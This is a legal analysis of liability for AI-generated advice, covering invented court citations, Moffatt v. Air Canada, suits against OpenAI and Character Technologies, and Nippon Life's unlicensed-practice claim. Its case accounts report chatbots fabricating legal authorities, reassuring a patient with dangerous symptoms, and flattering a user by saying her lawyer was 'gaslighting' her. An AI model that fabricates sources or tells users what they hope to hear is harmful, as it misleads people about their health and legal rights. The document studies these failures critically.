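One objection is that professionals take the blame for systems they cannot inspect. The doctor in the example does not know what text the model learned from or why it suggested a strain. Patients also find it harder to sue the developer, because the English law of strict product liability probably does not cover pure software. Mondaq's *Doctors bots and the buck* reports that Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors against claims, calls this a gap in the law.

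Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting of the Statement, told the Law Gazette that in the real world there is "someone who has decided to deploy AI for the purpose". He argues that this person's decision is usually the cause of the harm. Doctors also rely on scanners and drugs whose inner workings they have never examined, and the law requires only that they use them sensibly. JMW's *AI in the NHS* makes a similar point from the claimant's side, adding that doctors cannot give up their professional duties by deferring to technology.

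This reply is convincing when a solicitor pastes a client's problem into a public chatbot, because the solicitor chose the tool, owes the client a duty and could have checked the answer. It is weaker for a junior doctor whose hospital bought the tool, built it into the records system and set a workload that leaves little time for checking. The hospital will usually pay the damages, but the doctor may still face a disciplinary hearing. Amelie Berz, a legal scholar at Oxford, would place more weight on whether the institution had validated the tool and could explain its output.

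When the law excuses a careful doctor, the injured patient gets no compensation unless someone else is liable. Lavy accepts that there may be a "liability gap" where the AI caused harm even though using it was reasonable.

### When working without AI becomes careless

Professionals can also be liable for *not* using AI when a competent colleague would have. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* lists the Taskforce's three examples:

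- A radiologist does not use an affordable system that is extremely good at finding tumours.
- An auditor does not use AI to look for fraud among more transactions than people could ever check.
- A solicitor does not tell a client that AI could help to review a large volume of documents.

The auditor has no practical alternative to software, and the solicitor only has to mention an option. The radiologist's case is more controversial, because the radiologist would be liable for relying on the skill they trained for. A&O Shearman think professionals should normally be free to choose between suitable tools, and infer from the radiologist's case that liability is likely only where the tool could have made a major difference.

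The *Bolam* test, which requires the support of a responsible body of opinion but not a majority, suggests how the standard might shift. For some years, radiologists who use AI and those who do not may both be acting properly. Radiologists who do not use a tool will risk liability once the evidence for it is so strong that they have no logical reason to refuse it. Guidance from a professional body could make that happen sooner.

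High exam scores would not be strong enough evidence. The patient would also have to prove causation by showing that the tool would have found this tumour in time for treatment to help. That could be easier than proving what a chatbot would have said, because an expert can run the tool on the original scan.

American commentators expect a similar shift. The economist Anton Korinek says in Bloomberg Tax's *Medical Pros Risk Malpractice Suits by Avoiding AI Innovation* that AI use is becoming part of the standard of care but is "not quite there yet". He thinks this first requires clear evidence that AI is superior and a consensus that using it is best practice. Physicians Practice (2026) warns that care acceptable five years ago may no longer satisfy a jury.

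For now, American guidance leaves responsibility with the individual professional. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US physicians, advised that physicians remain responsible for how they use AI. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from the same year, says lawyers' existing ethical duties require them to have a reasonable understanding of an AI tool's abilities and limits. How much they must check its output depends on the tool and the task.

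These expectations are close to the Taskforce's, but they are enforced mainly through professional discipline. To get compensation, an injured American patient or client still has to prove malpractice under state law. Guidance may help show what a competent professional would have done, but it does not determine the outcome of the claim.

### Invented cases in court

Fabricated legal citations are the best-documented example of professionals failing to check AI output, partly because a judge or an opponent need only look up the case to find that it does not exist. Few people check hospital notes this way, so the large number of known legal failures does not show that lawyers are more careless than doctors.

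The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which two New York lawyers filed a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, quotes Judge Kevin Castel's remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material. It listed 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 the total had risen to 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026). Some of the increase may come from judges and opponents checking filings more closely. The database cannot show what share of AI-assisted filings contain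 fabrications, because nobody counts the filings without them or the fabrications that go unnoticed.

Most of these decisions involve people representing themselves. Stanford CIS examined 114 US cases involving lawyers and found that the lawyers overwhelmingly came from solo practices or small firms. These lawyers may have fewer colleagues to check their work, but the sample cannot establish that as the reason. Large firms may also be better at catching fabrications before a court sees them.

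In June 2025, the High Court in England considered lawyers' false citations in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* and another case heard with it. The judges referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that lawyers who cite invented cases could face contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, a police investigation. They also told the leaders of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to prevent such citations.

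Fabricated citations have kept appearing. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) recorded the hundredth suspected or confirmed UK case in October 2026. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. In one of them, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between two oil companies relied on a ruling that an AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge (Bot Mutiny, *England and Wales Courts*, 2026).

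Courts can fine lawyers, make them pay the other side's costs, remove them from the case or report them to a regulator. In November 2025 a UK tribunal referred a lawyer to the bar's regulator in *Munir*, which Charlotin lists as involving one fabricated case and four misrepresented ones. A month later, a federal court in Mississippi disqualified a lawyer, imposed a financial penalty and ordered an audit of all past filings.

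The heaviest penalties can also hurt the client. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge imposed sanctions that ended the case and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations. That payment does not compensate the client for the lost case. For that, the client would have to bring a separate negligence claim and prove that a careful lawyer would have got a better result.

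Professionals who use specialist software still need to check its answers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which 17% to 33% of answers from legal research tools that retrieve real documents were wrong or unsupported by the sources they cited. The tools may have improved since, but looking up a citation is so quick that a lawyer has little excuse for skipping it. Florida has changed its court rules to require filers to verify in their filings that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate.

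Looking up a citation catches only invented cases. The *Munir* entry suggests that misrepresented cases can be more common than invented ones in a filing, and someone has to read the judgment to find them.

Outside court, a client's remedy often depends on the contract. In October 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government, after an academic found that the report cited work that did not exist. Deloitte had used a language model to help prepare the report. A refund would not cover the cost of a bad decision based on the report.

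### When a company answers for its chatbot

A company can also give advice through a chatbot with no professional involved. The leading example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a Canadian small-claims tribunal decided in 2024. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers, and it suggested that he could apply for the reduction after buying his ticket. Another page on the airline's website said that he could not, and Air Canada refused to pay (Sookman, 2024).

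Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, "including a chatbot". The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt the difference between the two fares, according to Bristows' *AI chatbot flies solo and Air Canada foots the bill*.

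English courts need not follow this ruling. Wong's *Chatbots duty of care* describes it as apparently the only decision directly on the point, and notes that the tribunal found a duty of care without much discussion. The tribunal was deciding a small claim over an air fare, so it also had no need to consider how far the duty would extend if thousands of people relied on a chatbot for medical or financial advice.

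The Taskforce would first ask whether the chatbot's statement counts as the company's own. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) identifies three ways in which it might:

- The company presents the chatbot as speaking on its behalf.
- The company states or implies that the chatbot's answers are correct.
- Somebody at the company adopts a particular answer.

Air Canada would probably have met the first test, because a court is likely to treat answers from a chatbot on a company's website as given with the company's authority. But Slaughter and May explain that a company is probably not responsible for an answer's accuracy if it merely passes the answer on, clearly labels it as AI output and claims no knowledge of whether it is true.

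Attributing a false answer to the company does not prove that the company was negligent. The Taskforce would look for carelessness in how people designed, tested and deployed the chatbot. For example, a customer who relied on a false answer about mortgages from a bank's chatbot would have a stronger case if the bank had never tested the chatbot on mortgage questions than if it had tested it thoroughly and corrected every known error. Deceit would be much harder to prove, because the customer would have to show that someone at the bank intended the falsehood or was reckless about it.

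Bishop and Richards-Gaskin advise companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and that its answers may be wrong. Such a warning may help the company in court, but it does little to help a customer who cannot tell which answers to doubt. The warning is also hard to reconcile with a website that invites customers to ask the chatbot instead of phoning. A court would have to decide which message a reasonable customer would take more seriously.

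The same tests make it hard to hold a developer responsible for what its model writes. The Taskforce thinks a developer is unlikely to be "making a statement" to the people who use a chatbot built on its model, so a customer misled by a bank's chatbot should normally pursue the bank. Wong argues more broadly that anyone who releases a chatbot and markets it as an intelligent assistant should owe users a duty of care for negligent misstatements, as a human adviser would. His argument is strongest when a person asks the developer's own chatbot for advice, because no bank, hospital or lawyer is then involved as an intermediary.

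## Whether wrong advice can count as a defective product

Someone who asks ChatGPT directly about a symptom can usually claim only against OpenAI. To win in negligence, they have to prove that the company built or tested the model carelessly, and the company holds most of the evidence. Strict product liability removes the need to prove carelessness, so the claimant has to prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

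Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI on this basis in July 2026. In Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc* (2026), his lawyers allege that he told ChatGPT about dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure, and that it advised him to rest in a recliner and not to regard his condition as serious until he had at least eight more episodes. Hours before blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him on 13 July 2025, he mentioned tenderness in his groin, which ChatGPT described as "not something dangerous". His doctors thought his immobility had probably caused the clots.

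These allegations are unproven. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces lawsuit alleging ChatGPT provided inaccurate medical advice* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesman, who replied that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care.

### Three kinds of defect

A product has a *manufacturing defect* when it departs from its maker's design, like a car that left the factory with a cracked brake pipe. A chatbot's wrong answer seldom fits this definition, because everyone who uses a given version gets the same model, and if it produces a bad answer by chance, it does so because the developer chose to have it pick tokens partly at random. A claimant might have a manufacturing case if a server fault had corrupted the model.

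A *design defect* is present in every unit. Under California law, Winters can prove one by showing either that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use, or that the dangers of its design outweigh the benefits. On the second test, OpenAI could point to the harms of a more cautious chatbot. The chatbots in the psychiatric triage study already erred mostly by overrating urgency, and sending still more people to hospital would harm some of them. Winters would do better to propose a specific change, such as having ChatGPT ask about other symptoms before reassuring anyone, so that a jury could weigh its benefits against its drawbacks.

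A *warning defect* is a failure to tell users about a danger that the maker knew or could have known about. OpenAI told users in a label that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Winters calls this warning inadequate and alleges that ChatGPT's reminders to see a doctor became rarer as his conversations grew longer.

He would also have to show that a better warning would have changed what he did. OpenAI could argue that a sterner general label would have made no difference, because it would not have told him which answer to doubt. His claim would be stronger if it rested on the lack of a plain statement of doubt about the particular answer, since readers in the confidence experiments did respond to such statements.

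Strict liability is also less strict for design and warning defects than for manufacturing defects. Epstein Becker Green, a US law firm, notes that courts may ask whether the maker acted unreasonably, in which case the claimant has to produce some of the evidence they hoped to avoid. Winters therefore also pleads negligence, and accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence.

### Mushrooms, horseradish and aeronautical charts

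All of this assumes that product liability covers advice, but courts have long refused to apply it to the ideas in a book. In 1988 two mushroom enthusiasts ate wild mushrooms they had identified with *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, Putnam, which had bought finished copies from a British company and had neither written nor edited the text. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (Sneed, 1991), a federal appeals court applying California law rejected their claim.

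Judge Sneed held that a book's paper and print may be a product but its ideas are not. He feared that authors would stop sharing what they knew if they could be liable without fault, and he considered this a greater loss than any slowdown in the invention of new goods. The claimants proposed a narrower rule that would cover only instructions for dangerous activities. He rejected it because he saw no clear line between books containing such instructions and others that tell people how to live. He also rejected the negligence claim because he held that a publisher has no duty to check an author's facts.

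The claimants' best argument was that several courts had held aeronautical charts to be products, including one that left out the highest ground near a landing site. Like the mushroom guide, a chart is paper with information on it, and it causes a crash only because a pilot believes it. Sneed answered that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, whereas the guide was like a book on how to use a compass. He added that software might also count as a product if it failed to produce the result it was designed for.

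That remark helps people who sue chatbot makers, although Sneed did not need it to decide the case. A program that calculates a drug dose from a patient's weight is much like the chart, because it does one task and the user acts directly on the result. ChatGPT is harder to classify because it can calculate a dose in one reply and discuss in the next whether an elderly patient should have an operation. A product sold specifically for health questions, such as ChatGPT Health, has a more definite purpose, so a claimant can more easily say what it failed to do.

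The European Union's highest court reached a similar result by different reasoning. An Austrian newspaper recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and mistakenly told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. One reader kept it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service and the paper was only its medium. The error did not concern the presentation or use of the newspaper itself. The court left open claims on other grounds, such as fault.

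Neither ruling quite fits a chatbot. Putnam passed on a text written by others, whereas OpenAI trains the system that writes the answers. The horseradish column could have appeared in any newspaper, but a chatbot's purpose is to generate answers. Still, as with the mushroom guide, a chatbot's answer injures patients only if they believe it, and it is not obvious why a wrong sentence should count as a product because a machine composed it.

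### Suing over the design instead of the words

Claimants try to avoid the rule about ideas by complaining about how the developer designed the system. This succeeded at an early stage in *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he became attached to chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose characters imitate fictional people, celebrities and others. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of the chatbots. Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, and Google.

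The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case, so she had to assume that the facts Garcia alleged were true and decide only whether they could support a claim. She accepted that the app was a product where the claims arose from defects in the app, but not where they arose from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent content. The conversations may have caused the harm, but in her view the app's design had made them possible.

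She drew on an earlier Florida case against Lyft, the ride-hailing company, whose app had allegedly distracted a driver before he hit someone. That case was easier because a distracting screen is dangerous whatever words appear on it. Garcia's product claims went forward along with her claims for negligence and failure to warn. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death.

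Winters's lawyers apply the same approach to medical advice. The defects they list include sycophancy (a tendency to agree with and flatter the user), a confident, human-like manner, memory of earlier chats, and features that encouraged him to keep talking. They also argue that OpenAI could have made ChatGPT end conversations during a medical crisis, as it already did for some requests involving copyright.

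If ChatGPT had told Winters to go to hospital when he mentioned his groin, he would have had little reason to sue, even with the same flattery, memory and tone. A court that applied the Florida distinction strictly could therefore conclude that he is really complaining about a wrong answer.

His best reply is that he is complaining about the model's tendency to produce a certain kind of wrong answer. Training that rewards agreement can push a model towards telling worried users what they hope to hear, across millions of conversations. A developer can measure and reduce that tendency, which Putnam could not have done with a mushroom expert's beliefs.

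To prove this, Winters would need tests of the model he used, preferably with and without the alleged defect. His lawyers cite the Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health, which is weak evidence about how GPT-4o handled the signs of a blood clot. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health six months after his injury, and the emergencies it missed all involved one of two other illnesses. Parts of the complaint also seem to come from suits over mental health. For example, his lawyers write that consumers expect a chatbot not to encourage delusions, although his injury did not involve delusions.

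### Court decisions in 2026

Two 2026 rulings in lawsuits against OpenAI were procedural. In February, a San Francisco judge coordinated twelve suits as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (San Francisco Superior Court, 2026). The claimants allege psychological harm from conversations that reinforced delusions or endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Despite the proceeding's name, coordination only groups similar cases and does not settle whether ChatGPT is a product. In April, a federal judge refused to pause a suit about a man who killed his mother and then himself. The judge's reason, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), was that parallel state proceedings would not resolve all the claims.

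A verdict against social media companies may matter more. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that had harmed a young woman known as K.G.M. Epstein Becker Green describe this as a jury applying "product liability logic" to algorithms. But according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which argues for extending product liability to social media, the court was unwilling to do so and K.G.M. won on negligence. Both descriptions can be right, because the jury examined the companies' design choices much as it would have in a product case, but still had to find carelessness. A chatbot user could cite the verdict to show that a claim can rest on design, but not to avoid proving fault.

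Chambers and Partners' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) treats the Garcia ruling as confirmation that courts are extending this focus on design to AI systems. One trial judge's decision to let a case proceed is weak support for that conclusion, and other courts need not follow it.

Suits over plainly wrong advice are newer. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* suggests that Winters's case may be the first to test whether product liability applies to a chatbot's design. Garcia's earlier case tested that for a companion chatbot, but it did not involve incorrect medical information. In May 2026 another family sued over a fatal overdose, alleging that ChatGPT had given their son false information about drugs. OpenAI replied that the version he used is no longer available, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. Withdrawing a model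 may protect later users, but strict liability depends on the product's condition when the injured person received it.

### Free speech and Section 230

Even if a chatbot is a product, its maker may argue that the US First Amendment's protection of free speech bars the claim. Character Technologies argued that users have a right to receive what its chatbots write. The judge allowed the company to rely on its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. The defendants had compared the output to video games and social media without explaining how it expresses an idea.

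She found support in a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves a language model to decide which posts are hateful. The same doubt applies when a model gives professional advice. OpenAI may intend its model to be cautious about possible blood clots, but nobody there chose the words about Winters's groin.

The opposing argument is based on the reader's interest in getting information. An accurate explanation of blood clots is equally useful to a patient whether a doctor or a model wrote it, and a government that banned chatbots from discussing vaccines would restrict what people could learn. Courts could protect such answers without making developers immune from every claim, just as patients can sue for malpractice even though a doctor's advice is also speech.

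The defence is now at issue in a suit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI told a federal court that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow of one victim replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

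Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, is a separate defence. It stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that "another information content provider" supplied, so a web forum is normally not liable for a member's bad medical advice. The defence is harder for chatbot makers to use because the Act defines a provider as anyone even partly responsible for creating the information, and no other person wrote the answer that reassured Winters. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that text composed by AI could fall outside the section's protection, but the Court did not decide the point.

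Developers can reply that a model draws on other people's writing and responds to the user's own prompt. This argument is strongest when a chatbot quotes a web page, because a search engine that displayed the same passage would probably be immune. It is much weaker when a chatbot combines a man's symptoms with general medical knowledge and tells him to stay at home. The Garcia ruling offers little guidance on this argument because the defendants relied mainly on free speech and on the claim that the app was not a product.

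The two defences make it hard for either side to argue consistently. To defeat Section 230, a claimant argues that the developer created the advice, but to satisfy the product rule, the claimant argues that the case is not about the advice. A developer that calls the output its own protected expression cannot easily also claim that somebody else supplied it. The developer can avoid some of that difficulty by relying on users' right to receive the output, as Character Technologies did.

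### The revised European directive

European law is about to become more favourable to injured users. Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 directive that the court applied to the horseradish article. The new directive expressly treats software and AI systems as products, as Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) explains. In England, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 is narrower and probably covers AI only when it is part of a physical object, such as a smart fridge.

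The new directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, so the old rules still govern earlier products. Member states have until the same date to write it into national law. A delay in one country could matter, because a directive alone does not allow one private party to sue another.

The directive also addresses the problem that the evidence is inside the company. If a claimant presents enough to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must then presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

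- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.

If a claimant establishes a defect and the injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury. If the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove a defect or a causal link, the directive requires the court to presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

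Suppose a chatbot tells a German patient that her swollen calf is a muscle strain, and she later has a pulmonary embolism. She could ask for the developer's test results on similar cases. If they showed that the chatbot often missed clots, she would have good evidence of a defect. If the developer withheld them despite a court order, the court would presume a defect. A single wrong answer might not be enough, because the directive requires the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court may decide that this does not mean a chatbot that never makes mistakes.

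The patient might still face the horseradish ruling in a new form. The directive's preamble excludes information, such as the content of e-books, from the definition of a product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer is also information. The patient could reply that the answer is how the software behaves, and that software could hardly ever be unsafe if its output never counted. Her reading seems better for a system that composes its answers, but the Court of Justice may have to decide.

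The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, with exceptions for professional use. It does not cover *pure economic loss*, meaning financial loss that does not result from such damage. If the patient's embolism leaves her unable to work, she can claim her lost wages. But a tenant who gets the wrong appeal deadline from the same chatbot, or a saver who puts a pension into worthless bonds on its advice, has no claim under the directive, however large the loss.

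Strict product liability in the United States generally has the same limit. Readers of financial publications have struggled to recover losses from publishers even when suing for negligence, and Sneed cited a case in which investors who relied on inaccurate publications could not recover their losses. The tenant and the saver would have to sue for breach of contract, negligence or misrepresentation, and would usually need to prove a broken promise or fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but later withdrew it.

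## Whether a chatbot can practise law or medicine without a licence

Claimants can argue that a chatbot is a defective product, and they can also argue under licensing law that nobody had permission to give the advice. The licensing argument does not require the advice to be bad. A suspended lawyer who gives excellent advice, for example, is still practising without a licence.

### What licensing laws forbid and whom they protect

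Illinois has two statutes on unlicensed legal work, as Kalish (2026) explains in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*. The Attorney Act, from the mid-1800s, bars people without a licence from practising law. The Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act of 1917 bars corporations from providing legal services to customers. In a complaint under the Attorney Act, the insurer Nippon Life (2026) quotes a 1933 decision in which the Illinois Supreme Court defined legal practice very broadly, to include preparing court papers and other legal documents and, in general, "all advice to clients" on legal matters.

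Medical licensing works similarly. California's Business and Professions Code, for example, makes it an offence to diagnose, treat or prescribe for an illness without a certificate.

Licensing laws mainly protect the person who receives the advice. In *Robb v. Smith* (1841), the Illinois Supreme Court refused to accept a court paper that a litigant's unlicensed agent had signed, and wrote of protection against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". The rules on legal practice also protect the courts, which work badly when unqualified people conduct other people's cases.

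People may represent themselves without a licence, but this exemption does not cover anyone who helps them. Kalish thinks a friend who gave a litigant the kind of help ChatGPT can give would plainly be breaking the law. Yet litigants have long used books of legal forms, whose authors never learn who the reader is or what the dispute is about. A chatbot is available to anyone, like the book, but it responds to the facts of one person's case, as the friend does.

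### Where information becomes advice

Lawyers usually separate general information, which anyone may provide, from advice on a particular case. For example, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 60(b) allows a court to reopen a closed case on a few grounds, such as newly discovered evidence or misconduct by an opposing party. Explaining the rule counts as information, but telling a woman that it applies to how her settlement was reached is advice, and drafting her motion goes further.

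*GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) applies a test from *Togstad v. Vesely, Otto, Miller & Keefe*, a 1980 Minnesota case. Under the test, a lawyer-client relationship exists when someone seeks and receives legal advice from a lawyer in circumstances where a reasonable person would rely on it. Pierga argues that a person who gave ChatGPT's answers would probably have been practising law by this standard. But *Togstad* was a malpractice case against a licensed lawyer, and the court was deciding when a lawyer owes someone a duty, so the test is less useful for deciding whether something that is not a lawyer has practised law.

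Eran Kahana, a technology lawyer whom Pierga quotes, would look at what a developer built a system to do and to refuse. He argues that OpenAI gave ChatGPT no mechanism for refusing to cross the line between information and advice. Such a mechanism would be hard to design well, because the user supplies the facts that turn one into the other. If someone asks whether a settled case can be reopened and then adds that her lawyer made her sign a blank page, almost any useful reply becomes advice.

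The medical experiments suggest that chatbots should ask more questions before answering, as a doctor would. But each question makes the answer more specific to the patient, and so more like the work that the law reserves for doctors. A developer that wanted its chatbot to clearly give information rather than advice could have it ask fewer questions, but the chatbot would then be less careful.

### A settled disability claim

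Graciela Dela Torre had disability insurance with Nippon Life through her employer. The insurer stopped paying her benefits in November 2021 after deciding she was no longer disabled, and she sued. In January 2024 she accepted a settlement payment and gave up all claims connected with her policy. The court then dismissed her case with prejudice, so she could not bring it again.

A year later she told her lawyer that the settlement rested on errors and omissions. He disagreed and reminded her of what she had signed. According to Nippon Life, she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was "gaslighting" her (manipulating her into doubting her own judgement). ChatGPT answered that he was, and described his reply as invalidating her feelings and deflecting responsibility. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case.

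The reply about gaslighting may have done more damage than anything ChatGPT wrote about the law, because it led her to discard correct advice from a professional. But because it was an opinion about the tone of a letter, a rule restricting only legal advice might not have prevented it.

The motion ChatGPT wrote for Dela Torre was fluent but weak. It cited the right rule, 60(b). She argued that her own lawyer had pressured her into signing a blank signature page, but she relied on the part of the rule that concerns fraud and misconduct by the opposing party. The judge denied the motion in February 2025, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". By then she had used ChatGPT to start a second lawsuit against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon Life to it.

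News reports give different totals for her filings. The complaint lists 21 motions, eight notices and statements, and one subpoena in the first case after the motion to reopen. In the second case, it lists 44 motions, memoranda and similar papers, and 14 requests for judicial notice, which ask a court to accept a fact without proof. One document is in both of the last two lists, so the total by 4 March 2026 was

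30 + 44 + 14 − 1 = 87

not counting the motion to reopen or the complaints in the second case.

Nippon Life describes many of these papers as harassment. Dela Torre demanded that the insurer hand over its surveillance records within five days, in a case that had been closed for a year. When the insurer's lawyer asked for more time after an accident, she asked the court to make him prove his injuries.

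One filing cited *Carr v. Gateway, Inc.* as a 2013 decision of a federal court in South Carolina about an arbitration clause, but no such decision exists. When Nippon Life asked ChatGPT about the case, ChatGPT gave the same citation and year and a similar summary. The Illinois Supreme Court decided a case called *Carr v. Gateway* in 2011, also about arbitration, so the model may have attached a real name and subject to an invented citation. A reader who searched for the name alone could have found the real case and thought the reference was sound.

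### What Nippon Life has to prove

On 4 March 2026, Nippon Life sued OpenAI, but not Dela Torre, in the federal court for the Northern District of Illinois. It wants $300,000 for its legal costs, $10 million in punitive damages, and a declaration that OpenAI broke the Attorney Act. It also wants orders to stop OpenAI from helping Dela Torre and from practising law in Illinois.

| Claim | What Nippon Life has to prove | Main difficulty |
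|---|---|---|
| Tortious interference with a contract | OpenAI knew of the settlement and intentionally induced Dela Torre to break it, causing loss | She wanted to challenge the settlement before she consulted ChatGPT |
| Abuse of process | Dela Torre misused court procedures for an ulterior purpose, and OpenAI knowingly helped | The alleged purpose, revenge, was hers, and OpenAI would have to have known about it |
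| Unlicensed practice of law | OpenAI provided legal services in Illinois without a licence | Legislators wrote the Attorney Act with individual practitioners in mind |

The 1917 Act on corporations seems a better fit for a company that allegedly gives legal advice through a chatbot, but Kalish points out that Nippon Life did not rely on it. The insurer is also an unusual claimant under a licensing law, because it received no advice and the mistakes it complains of were in its opponent's papers. A court might still decide that its claim falls within the law's second purpose, protecting the legal system, but the person the law mainly protects is Dela Torre.

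The claim for abuse of process does not require a court to decide whether a chatbot can practise law, as National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026) notes. It also fits the facts better than the claim about the contract. Dela Torre might well have tried to reopen her case without ChatGPT, but she would have struggled to write 87 documents, particularly with the hand and elbow injuries behind her original claim.

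### A useful tool without knowledge or intent

In May 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reports OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is software rather than a person, and has no "legal knowledge or skill" to use. OpenAI argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, and that whether her arguments were proper was a matter for her and the judge in her case. It added that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice.

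Courts hold people who represent themselves responsible for what they file. Pierga mentions a Missouri litigant who had to pay $10,000 over an appeal containing invented cases and a Michigan litigant who was fined $2,900. In January 2026 the federal appeals court that covers Illinois declined to punish a man suspected of filing invented cases, but reminded litigants like him that "accuracy and honesty matter".

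In the same motion, OpenAI called ChatGPT "a helpful tool" that advances access to justice, and argued that ChatGPT "does not and cannot have" the knowledge and intent the claims require. Kalish thinks OpenAI wants the benefit of two conflicting descriptions of ChatGPT, as capable of excellent legal work and as a mere predictor of words.

These two positions are partly compatible. A book of forms helps litigants without intending anything, and a program can draft a good motion without wanting anyone to break a contract. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT has no legal knowledge or skill is harder to defend. If "knowledge" implies understanding, critics such as Quattrociocchi and colleagues would agree with OpenAI. But a tool with no legal skill in the ordinary sense would be little help to someone drafting a motion, and an earlier version of ChatGPT passed the bar exam.

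The argument that a language model has no mind is also much stronger against some of the claims than others. Interference with a contract requires intent, and helping someone to abuse the courts requires knowledge. But the Attorney Act, at least on its face, applies to conduct regardless of intent, so someone who drafts a neighbour's court papers for a fee breaks it even if they mean well. To defeat this claim, OpenAI needs to show that supplying the software is not practising law, or that Dela Torre did the legal work. Its argument about self-representation is more useful here than its argument about how language models function.

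Kalish also describes Nippon Life's reply, which shifts attention from ChatGPT to OpenAI. The insurer argues that a company is responsible for its tool, that OpenAI showed its intent in how it trained the model, and that it knew about Dela Torre's chats because it monitors users' conversations. This shift is sensible because OpenAI is the defendant and a company can know and intend things in law, but the argument still has gaps. OpenAI surely knew that people used ChatGPT for legal help, but that does not mean it knew about this settlement. A computer may store or scan a conversation without any employee learning its contents. Training a model to keep users engaged, as Nippon Life alleges, is also different from intending one of them to break a contract.

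The insurer relies on *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about a program that played the online game World of Warcraft automatically. The game's terms forbade such programs, and the program's developer knew this. Almost every use of the program broke the same contract because it was made for one game, whereas ChatGPT has many uses that break no contract. The appeals court also sent the question of interference with contract back for trial without finally deciding it.

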